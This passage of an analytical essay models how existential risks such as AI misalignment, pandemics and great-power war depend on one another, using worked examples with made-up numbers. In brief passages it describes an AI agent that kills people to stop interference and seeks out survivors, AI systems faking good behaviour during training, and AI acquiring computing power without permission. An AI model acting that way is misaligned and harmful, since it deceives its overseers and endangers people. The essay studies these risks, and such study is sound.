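Dependence is easier to study when researchers can observe both events. In his course notes *Competing Risks*, Rodríguez (2001) gives the example of people who drop out of a long-running survey. Researchers can sometimes trace them and find out when they died, which gives both the dropout date and the date of death for the same person. Survivable catastrophes are similar, since people who live through a war can record whether a pandemic follows.

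The notes *Heckman and Honoré (1989)* explain that differences between people, such as whether they smoke, can also reveal the dependence if they affect the risks in a regular way and vary widely enough. For example, if some people had almost no risk of heart disease, their deaths would show the risk of cancer by itself. Real data rarely include such people. For catastrophes, the nearest equivalent is the time before AI, but that period also lacked modern biotechnology, so it is a poor guide to pandemic risk in a future without AI.

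### Replacing independence with a range

President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, but the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer was almost the same in 2000 as in 1973. Deaths from heart disease had fallen sharply. The people saved from heart disease lived long enough to be at risk of cancer, and they may have been especially prone to it because smoking and obesity contribute to both diseases. This could have hidden progress against cancer.

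Honoré and Lleras-Muney looked for that progress without assuming that the two diseases were independent. They assumed that the changes between 1970 and 2000 multiplied everyone's time until death from cancer by one factor and their time until death from heart disease by another. They kept each pair of factors for which some pattern of dependence could reproduce the recorded deaths.

| Increase in time until death from cancer, 1970–2000 | Assuming independence | Allowing dependence |
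|---|---|---|
| White men | about 6% | about 10% |
| White women | about 9% | about 20% |

For lung cancer, allowing for dependence changed even the direction of Honoré and Lleras-Muney's estimates. When they assumed independence, they found that time until death had shortened for every group, by as much as 15 percent. When they allowed for dependence, they found that it had lengthened by about 17 percent for white men and 13 percent for white women. The results for black Americans were less reliable, partly because of errors in recorded ages. They published the final version of their study in 2006, and a 2023 reanalysis by Kim found different patterns.

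Their ranges were very narrow only because of the assumption about multiplying. When they dropped it for heart disease, the factor for cancer typically ranged from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the time until death from cancer might have halved or more than doubled. Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026), in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, describe this as a general dilemma. Without extra assumptions the ranges are too wide to be informative, and no data can test the assumptions that narrow them.

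Some comparisons don't require knowing the dependence. Shih and colleagues consider two characteristics that both affect one risk but not the other. If blood pressure and cholesterol affected heart disease but not cancer, any dependence between the diseases would multiply both characteristics' effects on overall survival by the same factor. Dividing one effect by the other cancels that factor, so researchers could still tell from the data which characteristic matters more.

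Assuming independence also distorted the estimates for cancer more than those for heart disease, which killed more people. Honoré and Lleras-Muney explain that the possible bias is greatest for the smallest risks. If AI is the largest terminal risk, a mistake about dependence could bias the estimates for the other risks more than the estimate for AI.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

The most severe catastrophes have never happened, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out, so researchers can't count past cases. One alternative is to ask people for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an AI misalignment catastrophe if a great-power war happens and if it doesn't.

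The answers have to fit together. The overall AI risk must equal

P(war) × P(AI catastrophe given war) + P(no war) × P(AI catastrophe given no war)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of a war at 20 percent, the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, and the chance of an AI catastrophe if there is a war at 15 percent. These estimates imply an 8.75 percent chance of an AI catastrophe if there is no war, and a 30 percent chance of a war if there is an AI catastrophe. If she puts that last chance at 60 percent instead, at least one of her estimates is wrong, and she can decide which to change.

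This kind of check also works on published estimates. In a database of existential risk estimates, Aird (2020) interprets remarks by the AI researcher Rohin Shah to mean that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is about 5 percent overall and about 70 percent if AI advances in a sudden jump. These figures are consistent only if Shah gave a sudden jump a chance of no more than about 7 percent.

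A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate. Someone who puts AI risk at 10 percent with or without a war will pass every test of coherence, because assuming independence is always coherent. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. People also don't always revise their forecasts the way they said they would. For example, forecasts of an epidemic barely moved after AI matched expert virologists.

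The wording of the question also affects how useful an estimate is. Ord's estimate for great-power war was based on knowing that no such war would happen, which is different from preventing one. His question about climate change is more useful to someone choosing a project. He imagined a century in which climate change somehow wasn't an issue, and guessed that existential risk would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower.

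Few people have made the forecasts that would be most useful here. Aird's database had only six conditional estimates in 2020, and none linked AI to war or pandemics. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues have since developed a way to find good questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three generalists with strong forecasting records, and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. Researchers could use similar interviews to ask which events would change people's views about two risks at once.

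### Drawing the causes

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each event for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete outcome. In the example below, which uses made-up numbers, a breakdown in international cooperation can lead to war, either can lead developers to cut AI testing short, and poor testing makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

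| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cooperation breaks down | 30% |
| War | 40% after a breakdown, 10% otherwise |
| Developers cut testing short | 80% with a breakdown and a war, 50% with only one of them, 20% with neither |
| AI catastrophe | 20% if they cut testing short, 5% otherwise |

In this network the overall AI risk is 10.2 percent. It is 15.3 percent in worlds with a war and 9.0 percent in worlds without one, so learning that there will be no war lowers the estimate by 1.2 percentage points. Preventing war would lower the risk by less, to about 9.35 percent, because cooperation might still break down. The war itself therefore accounts for about 0.85 of the 1.2 points, and the other 0.35 or so arises because the absence of war is evidence that cooperation has not broken down.

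The diagram also reduces the number of estimates required. Four yes-or-no events have 16 possible combinations, which would take 15 separate probabilities to describe, but the diagram needs only nine because it leaves out some arrows. For example, it has no arrow from war to AI catastrophe, and this amounts to assuming that war affects AI risk only through testing. The result is wrong if war also puts AI in charge of weapons.

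The arrows in the diagram can't form a loop, but war may affect AI and AI may cause war. The usual solution is to give each event a date, so that AI progress in 2028 can affect the chance of war in 2029, and a war in 2029 can affect AI testing in 2030. This makes the diagram more realistic but adds numbers to estimate.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends building such scenarios before estimating any probabilities. It finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. In one example, an analyst treats every phishing attack as independent and underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds, because real attackers learn from their first hundred failures.

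### Borrowing from history

We can sometimes use history to estimate one link in a causal diagram, even if we can't estimate the whole diagram that way. For example, past wars might show how often governments at war relax safety rules for a new technology, though not how often war leads to an AI catastrophe.

The samples are small. If historians found ten suitable wars and governments relaxed the rules in six of them, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from 26 to 88 percent. That calculation assumes the wars are independent of each other and similar to a future one. A government that relaxed the rules for explosives factories might be more careful with a technology that could escape its control, or less careful if it thought the technology would decide the war.

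The historical record is also biased in a way that more research can't correct, because anyone who studies it lives in a world where humanity survived. Even if some kinds of war often led to human extinction, historians would never observe a case.

### Leaving the dependence open

An analyst can also consider every amount of overlap that the separate probabilities allow. For the terminal risks used earlier, 10 percent for AI and 5 percent for a pandemic, removing the AI risk lowers the total risk by 5 to 10 percentage points, and removing the pandemic risk lowers it by 0 to 5.

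A modest assumption narrows these ranges considerably. Suppose experts agree only that a terminal pandemic is at most three times as likely in worlds with an AI catastrophe as it is overall. The probability of both happening would then be at most 1.5 percent, so removing the AI risk would be worth at least 8.5 percentage points and removing the pandemic risk at least 3.5. This assumption is still a judgement about dependence, but it is much easier to defend than an exact correlation.

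Some decisions don't require an estimate of the overlap. Removing the AI risk is worth 5 points more than removing the pandemic risk whatever the overlap, so the AI project is the better choice if the two cost the same. If the AI project costs three times as much, the overlap matters, because the pandemic project is better value if the risks are independent but worthless if the overlap is as large as possible.

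### One assumption behind several estimates

Dependence can also exist in people's beliefs. Suppose an analyst thinks states are equally likely to cooperate well or badly over the next century, and uses the following made-up numbers.

| | States cooperate well | States cooperate badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| Terminal pandemic risk | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Total risk | 5.9% | 22.7% | 14.3% |

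Analysts often handle uncertainty by running thousands of simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from a range. If this analyst drew the two risks separately, the average total would be 14.5 percent, which is almost right. But the simulations would give only a 25 percent chance that the total is as high as 22.7 percent, while the analyst's beliefs imply a 50 percent chance. The analyst could avoid this mistake by drawing the level of cooperation first and then using the risks that go with it.

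Different people's estimates may also share an assumption. Aird warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had talked or seen each other's numbers. Twenty similar forecasts may therefore contain little more information than one. Asking each person for one estimate assuming good cooperation and another assuming bad cooperation would show whether they disagree about AI or only about politics.

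### When two warnings are better than one

Beliefs can also be negatively dependent. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) considers misaligned AI and the Great Filter, the hard step that may explain why astronomers see no aliens. The Great Filter is probably not misaligned AI. Miller assumes that humanity faces at most one of these dangers, and argues that convincing evidence for both may be more reassuring than convincing evidence for one.

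A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, before we see any evidence, there is a 10 percent chance that the filter lies ahead of us, a 10 percent chance that AI is the danger, and an 80 percent chance that neither is true. A warning about either danger appears 90 percent of the time if that danger is real, 10 percent if neither is real, and 1 percent if the other one is real.

| Evidence | Chance that the filter or AI is a real danger |
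|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| A warning about the filter | 53% |
| Warnings about both | 18% |

At least one of the two warnings must be false. Under these assumptions, two false alarms in a safe world are a more likely explanation than one true warning and one very rare false alarm.

The result depends heavily on that 1 percent. If the false alarm rate were 10 percent whether or not the other danger was real, a second warning would raise the chance of danger from 56 to 69 percent. Miller's argument also doesn't apply to AI and pandemics, because both can be real dangers in the same world.

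### Can evidence settle these probabilities at all?

A debate in 2026 raised the more basic doubt that evidence may not be able to determine the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, let alone its dependence on another. People update their beliefs by comparing how well rival theories predicted what they saw. The theory that AI systems will eventually deceive and overpower people and the theory that institutions will keep AI safe may both predict the same uneventful years at first. If so, those years give people no reason to change their views.

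Even if nobody has ever seen an asteroid impact, astronomers agree on the laws of motion, so measuring an asteroid's path brings their estimates of the risk closer together. With AI, people disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and the same news can move their estimates in opposite directions. If a new model finds thousands of software flaws, one person may raise their estimate because they see a dangerous ability, while another may lower theirs because they see a chance to fix the flaws.

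Critics reply that the theories do make different predictions about things people can observe now, such as how algorithms learn and how companies and governments behave. If so, and ten independent observations are each 1.2 times as likely under one theory as under the other, someone who began with even odds should end with odds of about six to one in favour of the first. This works only if people agree on which theory each observation favours, and they often disagree.

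Another reply is that a government must decide how much to spend on a danger even if nobody can quantify it, and spending nothing treats the danger as negligible. A wide range of probabilities would be more honest than an exact figure or no estimate.

The two sides could make progress by agreeing in advance on an observable warning sign and what it would mean. For example, they might agree that an AI system acquiring large amounts of computing power without permission would make a catastrophe more likely. To help estimate dependence, the sign would have to be relevant to two risks. One possible sign is rival governments no longer sharing information about both AI accidents and disease outbreaks. Forecasters could say beforehand how much that would raise their estimate of each risk.

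### Which method to use first

It makes sense to begin with bounds, because they take little work to calculate and may show that the best choice is the same for every possible overlap. In that case, nobody needs to estimate the dependence.

If the choice does change, the next step is to draw a causal diagram, which can separate the effect of preventing an event from the effect of learning that it won't happen. The arrows between events people have observed repeatedly, such as disease outbreaks and factory closures, should be estimated from data. Historical comparisons are the next best source, followed by conditional forecasts. Touzet and colleagues recommend using formal procedures to collect expert judgements, training the experts to give well-calibrated probabilities, and choosing diverse panels. The experts should also answer enough overlapping questions to reveal contradictions in their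 answers.

An analyst can then change each uncertain number and see whether the decision changes. Further research is most useful on the numbers that change it. Analysts should choose a single correlation directly only as a last resort, because it leaves out the reasons for the link and can't show what prevention would do. Assuming independence also needs justification. A lack of data showing a link isn't enough, because Tsiatis proved that records of competing risks would be compatible with independence even if the risks were linked.

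## How should effort be divided among dependent risks?

The examples so far mostly changed one link at a time. The model below combines a common cause, a war that humanity would probably survive, and two terminal risks. All its numbers are made up.

International cooperation has a 30 percent chance of breaking down this century. The chance of a great-power war is 30 percent if cooperation breaks down and 5 percent if it doesn't, which makes it 12.5 percent overall. War makes both AI and pandemics more dangerous and has a small chance of ending humanity directly.

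| Terminal catastrophe | Without a war | With a war | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misalignment catastrophe | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 3% | 1.25% |
| The war itself | 0% | 1% | 0.125% |
| At least one of them | 8.9% | 19.3% | 10.2% |

The model treats the terminal risks as independent of each other once we know whether there is a war. In a century without a war, humanity's chance of survival is therefore 92 percent of 99 percent, or 91.1 percent. With a war, it is 84 percent of 97 percent of 99 percent, or 80.7 percent. Weighting these by the chances of peace and war gives an 89.78 percent chance of survival, which is a total risk of 10.22 percent.

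An analyst who knew only the overall probabilities and assumed the risks were independent would put total risk at 10.25 percent. That estimate is almost exactly right, but the analyst would badly misjudge the value of some measures.

| Measure | Fall in total risk, assuming independence | Fall in total risk, with the links |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the AI risk | 8.88 points | 8.85 points |
| Preventing the war | 0.11 points | 1.30 points |
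| Removing the pandemic risk | 1.14 points | 1.12 points |
| Preventing the breakdown | 0.07 points | 0.78 points |

If the risks are treated as independent, removing the pandemic risk looks ten times as valuable as preventing the war. When the links are included, preventing the war is more valuable than removing the pandemic risk. It lowers the AI risk from 9 to 8 percent and the pandemic risk from 1.25 to 1 percent, and it removes the 0.125 percent chance that the war itself is terminal. These reductions add up to 1.375 percentage points, or 1.30 after subtracting the overlap. Nearly three-quarters of the benefit comes from the lower AI risk.

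Preventing the breakdown is worth 0.78 points because it would prevent three-fifths of the possible wars. This is probably an underestimate, since in the model a breakdown does harm only by causing war. If a breakdown also made governments slower to report outbreaks or agree on limits for AI, preventing it would be worth more.

The links between risks barely change the value of removing the AI risk, because the other terminal risks are too small to overlap with much of it. The links matter most for the value of preventing the war, which rarely ends humanity by itself and so would look minor in a list of terminal risks.

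The total chance of at least one catastrophe is a poor guide to whether an analyst has modeled the dependence between risks correctly. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives an example of two rare events with probabilities of at most 0.25 and 0.035 percent. The chance of at least one of them is at most 0.285 percent, to three significant figures, under every dependence assumption the paper tries except the strongest possible overlap.

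### If war halts AI

Now suppose that a war would destroy chip factories and that people would use the resulting delay to make AI safer. If the AI risk after a war is then 4 percent instead of 16 and everything else stays the same, total risk is 8.78 percent. Preventing the war would raise total risk by 0.14 points, to 8.92 percent, and preventing the breakdown would raise it by 0.08 points. Assuming independence would again give almost the right total, 8.77 percent, but it would not show that preventing war now increases total risk instead of reducing it.

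Whether one catastrophe would raise or lower the risk of another therefore needs a separate argument. In this model, preventing a war raises total risk only if the war would cut the AI risk from its peacetime 8 percent to below about 5.2 percent, because a war also adds to the pandemic risk and can be terminal itself. Someone unsure whether war would double the AI risk or halve it should still expect prevention to lower total risk, unless they are more than 90 percent confident that war would halve it.

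This count also leaves out the people the war would kill. If the war would kill 100 million, a 12.5 percent chance of it means 12.5 million expected deaths. A 0.14-point rise in the chance of extinction means about 11 million, if we count only people alive today, as Gowers did. Preventing the war would then prevent more expected deaths than it added, even in the version where it raises total risk. Counting future generations would reverse that result, but anyone who opposed preventing a war on those grounds would be relying on a very uncertain guess about how war affects AI.

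### Dividing value by cost

Funders can't eliminate a risk entirely, so they have to compare what real projects would achieve for their cost. In the version where war makes AI riskier, a 1 percent relative cut in the AI risk lowers total risk by 0.089 percentage points. Achieving the same reduction would take a relative cut of 6.8 percent in the chance of war, 7.9 percent in the pandemic risk, or 11.3 percent in the chance of a breakdown. An analyst who assumed the risks were independent would calculate that the chance of war had to be cut by 79 percent.

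That difference can reverse a decision. Suppose $100 million spent on AI safety would cut AI risk by 1 percent of its size, and a $20 million diplomatic programme would cut the chance of war by 3 percent, from 12.5 to about 12.1 percent.

| Project | Fall in total risk per $100 million, assuming independence | Fall in total risk per $100 million, with the links |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 0.089 points | 0.089 points |
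| Diplomacy | 0.017 points | 0.195 points |

Diplomacy is more than twice as good per dollar when the links between risks are counted, but only a fifth as good when they are not. This assumes that the programme would stay as effective per dollar as it grew, which is unlikely, so the figures are best treated as a reason to fund the first $20 million.

The figures also assume that each effect lasts the whole century. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, calls the length of an effect its persistence. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years before the next government repeals it, whereas a space shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. If the diplomatic programme worked for only ten years, and the chance of war were spread evenly over the century, it would achieve about a tenth as much. AI safety would then be a much better choice,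 provided its own effect lasted. But the programme would keep much of its value if the most dangerous AI systems arrived during those ten years.

The value of one project also depends on whether others succeed. If somebody removed the AI risk, preventing the war would lower total risk by 0.37 points instead of 1.30. Doing both would lower total risk by 9.22 points, about a point less than the sum of their separate values. This is another reason to compare complete budgets, as Elga and colleagues recommend, and to revise a budget when one of the risks changes.

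### Measures that work on several risks

Whether a common cause deserves priority depends on how easily people can change it. In the combined model, cutting the chance of a breakdown by one percentage point lowers total risk by only 0.026 points, while cutting the AI risk by one point lowers it by 0.98 points.

Weakening the link between two risks may take less effort than preventing the catastrophe that raises the other risk. Safeguards that kept the AI risk at 8 percent even during a war would lower total risk by 0.96 percentage points, nearly three-quarters as much as preventing the war would.

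Some preparations help people survive many kinds of disaster. *No Place to Hide?* reviews how well different parts of the world would withstand seven kinds, including nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and large cyberattacks. The features that most often help are isolation, the ability to grow enough food, good government and a lack of single points of failure. Australia does well against the widest range, but no place is resilient against all seven, and even Australia would depend on continued trade and cooperation. The features also conflict, since an isolated island may escape a pandemic but struggle to replace broken machinery. The study doesn't cover misaligned AI, which could deliberately seek out the places that other disasters would spare.

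### Defence in depth

After choosing a risk, a funder still has to decide at which stage to fight it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability of doing so is

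p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that these chances are 50, 40 and 5 percent for some pathogen, which gives a 1 percent risk of extinction. Halving any of the three would halve the risk, but taking two percentage points off a smaller chance reduces the risk more than taking them off a larger one. Lowering c from 50 to 48 percent reduces the risk of extinction by 0.04 percentage points, while lowering e from 5 to 3 percent reduces it by 0.4 points. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise funders to ask which of the three they can halve the most times, instead of comparing percentage points.

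A layer that almost always fails may be a poor place to spend money. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, its effects will be global almost at once, and people can do little to lower g. Money would do more good spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, the cheapest improvements in each run out as spending grows, so a large budget should cover all three layers. A small budget may run out before it is worth moving to another layer.

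Prevention also stops catastrophes that would have killed millions without ending humanity, a benefit that isn't counted in total risk. Resilience against extinction makes a difference only in the rare cases where the other layers fail. Someone who counts all deaths should therefore spend more on prevention than the formula would assign.

The layers are probably weaker against AI than against most other dangers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its aims. Prevention may fail because nobody foresees the danger, and response may fail because the AI gains power in one large step. Resilience may fail too, because the AI could anticipate the survivors' plans. A remote shelter could protect people from a virus, which spreads only where its carriers go, but might not protect them from an opponent that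 was looking for them.

The formula already allows for some dependence between the layers, because g and e are conditional on the danger getting through the earlier ones. However, it doesn't show how a measure in one layer affects another. For example, restricting travel during a pandemic could slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

One disaster can also disable the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the crowding prevented planes from using the separate taxiing and take-off routes that would normally have kept them apart. The combined model includes a similar effect, with war tripling the risk of a terminal pandemic.

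The three authors leave open how to divide money between different risks. *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, by the statistician Adam Howes, gives a formula that could help. It multiplies the chances that a threat gets through each layer of defence to find the probability of each terminal catastrophe, then multiplies the chances of escaping each catastrophe to find humanity's chance of survival. Howes doubts that every halving is equally valuable, and in the combined model they are not. Halving the chance that AI gets through one of its layers lowers total risk by 4.4 percentage points, while doing the same for pandemics lowers it by 0.56. Counting halvings is a good way to choose between layers of defence against the same risk, but not between risks.

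Howes's formula assumes that the risks are independent. To include a link between them, such as war, the combined model applies the formula twice, once for worlds with a war and once for worlds without one, and averages the results.

### Safeguards that fail for different reasons

Using several methods to keep AI aligned adds little protection if they fail together, as the backup generators at Fukushima did. To see which methods might fail together, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judged seven existing or proposed methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems learning to fake good behaviour early in training.

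Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses are "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, and a method in which people break every task into small steps for AI to learn. These would be much more expensive or produce less capable systems.

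Two of the remaining methods complement each other. In one, AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and in the other, engineers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Both clearly fail under only one of the seven conditions, when a system behaves well in training but generalises from it dangerously. It is unknown whether the two would work together in practice.

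These judgements come from two researchers, who call them exploratory, and they don't measure how often any method fails. But the judgements support spending more on methods that fail for different reasons, even if those methods are less reliable. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 20 percent of the time. Adding a second one that also fails 20 percent of the time, but shares three-quarters of its failures with the first, leaves a 15 percent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 40 percent of the time, but independently of the first, leaves an 8 percent chance.

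One of the seven conditions is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety. War might well cause this, and developers would then have only the cheap methods, which tend to fail together.

### When the dependence is unknown

The combined model uses exact numbers for links that nobody has measured. Ferson and colleagues suggest calculating the full range of results that the separate probabilities allow. Given the combined model's overall probability for each terminal risk, total risk must lie between 9 and 10.4 percent. If the terminal risks can only be positively dependent, total risk can't exceed 10.25 percent, the figure under independence.

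The value of removing a risk can vary much more. The figures for preventing the war assume that a world where someone prevented it would have the same risks as a world where no war was coming.

| Measure | Least it could be worth | Most it could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the AI risk | 7.6 points | 9 points |
| Removing the pandemic risk | 0 points | 1.25 points |
| Preventing the war | −1.3 points | 10.4 points |

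Preventing the war would eliminate all the risk if terminal catastrophes happened only after wars. It would do the most harm if AI and pandemics ended humanity only in peacetime, because it would expose more possible futures to them. So even when we know the total risk to within 1.4 points, we can't tell from the separate probabilities whether preventing war is the second-best measure, behind reducing AI risk, or makes things worse.

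Agreeing on the direction of the link would help considerably. If everyone accepted that war doesn't lower the combined risk from other causes, they would also accept that preventing war can't do harm, and the lower limit would rise from −1.3 to zero.

*Correlation uncertainty* (Bauch and Hartmann, 2025) models a cautious person who knows the probability of each event but considers many ways in which the events could be related. The person judges each option by its worst expected result across these possibilities. Bauch and Hartmann apply the model to a government choosing between cutting carbon emissions and spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere. The value of cutting emissions depends only on how sensitive the climate is. Spraying could have devastating side effects if a sensitive climate coincided with a certain reaction of the atmosphere to the particles. The less the government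 knows about how often the two coincide, the less attractive spraying becomes, even though it might protect against severe warming.

Applied to the combined model, the rule gives a strange result.

| Measure | Highest total risk that could remain |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10.4% |
| Preventing the war | 11.7% |
| Removing the pandemic risk | 9.1% |
| Removing the AI risk | 1.4% |

A funder who followed the rule would refuse to prevent the war even if it cost nothing, because in the worst case AI and pandemics end humanity only when the great powers are at peace. Hardly anyone believes that. The rule is much more sensible when the decision-maker first excludes absurd relationships between the risks, as Bauch and Hartmann allow.

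Different kinds of caution can also lead to different choices, although the two considered here both put AI first. If we judge by the highest total risk that could remain, removing the pandemic risk gets full credit, because total risk is highest when pandemics never overlap with AI catastrophes. It gets no credit if we judge by the smallest possible benefit, because every terminal pandemic might strike a world that AI was going to destroy.

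Some people dislike this kind of uncertainty enough to act inconsistently. In *Ambiguous Correlation*, Epstein and Halevy (2017) showed people two urns, each with two balls that could be red or black. People could bet on the colour of a ball from one urn, or on whether balls drawn from both urns would match. If someone prefers betting on red to betting on a match, and also prefers betting on black to betting on a mismatch, no set of probabilities can explain both choices. Red would have to be more likely than a match and black more likely than a mismatch, but the chances of red and black add up to 100 percent, and so do the chances of a match and a mismatch. Such a person probably dislikes not knowing how the urns are related.

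Epstein and Halevy analysed the choices of 129 people, 35 of whom chose in ways that no probabilities could explain. Of those 35, 25 favoured the bets on a single urn. When 74 other people were asked to put a price on each bet, 43 gave inconsistent answers, but the split was more even, with 25 favouring a single urn and 18 favouring both. The participants were betting for about $25, so this is weak evidence about governments or foundations, but it suggests that some funders may undervalue work on war or cooperation simply because its benefits depend on an unknown link.

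### What finding out is worth

Research on a link between risks is useful only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose a funder can afford to halve either the chance of war or the pandemic risk, but not both, and thinks war is equally likely to double or halve the AI risk.

| Project | If war doubles AI risk | If war halves AI risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the chance of war | 0.65 points | −0.07 points | 0.29 points |
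| Halving the pandemic risk | 0.56 points | 0.58 points | 0.57 points |

Without more information, the funder should choose the pandemic project. If research could settle the question first, the funder would choose the better project in each case and gain 0.62 points on average. The research is therefore worth about 0.05 points, or 8 percent of what the pandemic project achieves. If a third project could halve the AI risk for the same price, it would be worth 4.4 points in one case and 3.7 in the other. The funder would choose it whatever the research found, so the research would have no value for this decision.

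When losses vary in size, research that measures their correlation may not help much. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) cites earlier work which found that limits on the correlation between two losses hardly change the worst case for their sum. Research on how a war would affect AI testing or chip supplies would probably be more useful.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure how informative different questions are by asking eight skilled forecasters how the answer to each would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from expert interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But the method measures changes in forecasters' beliefs, and these changes may not make their forecasts more accurate.

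### The case for concentrating on AI

Someone could accept all of this and still put all their effort into reducing AI risk. In the combined model, removing the AI risk is worth at least 7.6 points however much the risks overlap, more than six times the maximum value of removing the pandemic risk. Because the risks are linked, AI work also provides some of the benefits of work on other risks. For example, AI safeguards that hold up during a war remove much of the harm the war would do. Aligned AI might also reduce the other risks, although it could make some of them worse.

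The other dangers may also be less likely to end humanity than the model assumes. *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction. But the review also gives a reason to work on them, since a civilisation that avoids such disasters would have more resources, better coordination and more foresight for dealing with greater threats. In the combined model's terms, war and pandemics might matter more as risk factors than as terminal risks.

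The case for concentrating on AI depends heavily on how large the AI risk is. If it were a tenth as large, at 0.8 percent without a war and 1.6 percent with one, removing the pandemic risk would be worth 1.23 points, removing the AI risk 0.89 and preventing the war 0.46. Pandemics would then come first, and concentrating on AI would need other support, such as evidence that AI work was unusually cheap or neglected.

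People who disagree about the size of the AI risk may keep disagreeing for some time. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out what would change the minds of people worried about AI and of sceptics. The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics looked for demonstrations of harmful AI and the development of lethal technologies.

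AI risk may also be harder to reduce. Removing it is worth about eight times as much as removing the pandemic risk, so a dollar spent on pandemic work does more good if it cuts pandemic risk by a proportion more than eight times as large as the same dollar would cut AI risk. The first few projects in a neglected area, such as stockpiling protective equipment, could achieve this even if the field as a whole does not.

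The size of the budget matters for the same reason. A donor with a few million dollars could reasonably give it all to AI safety, because that would not use up the best opportunities there. A large government could fund most of the promising AI projects and still have money left, which might be best spent on preventing a war.
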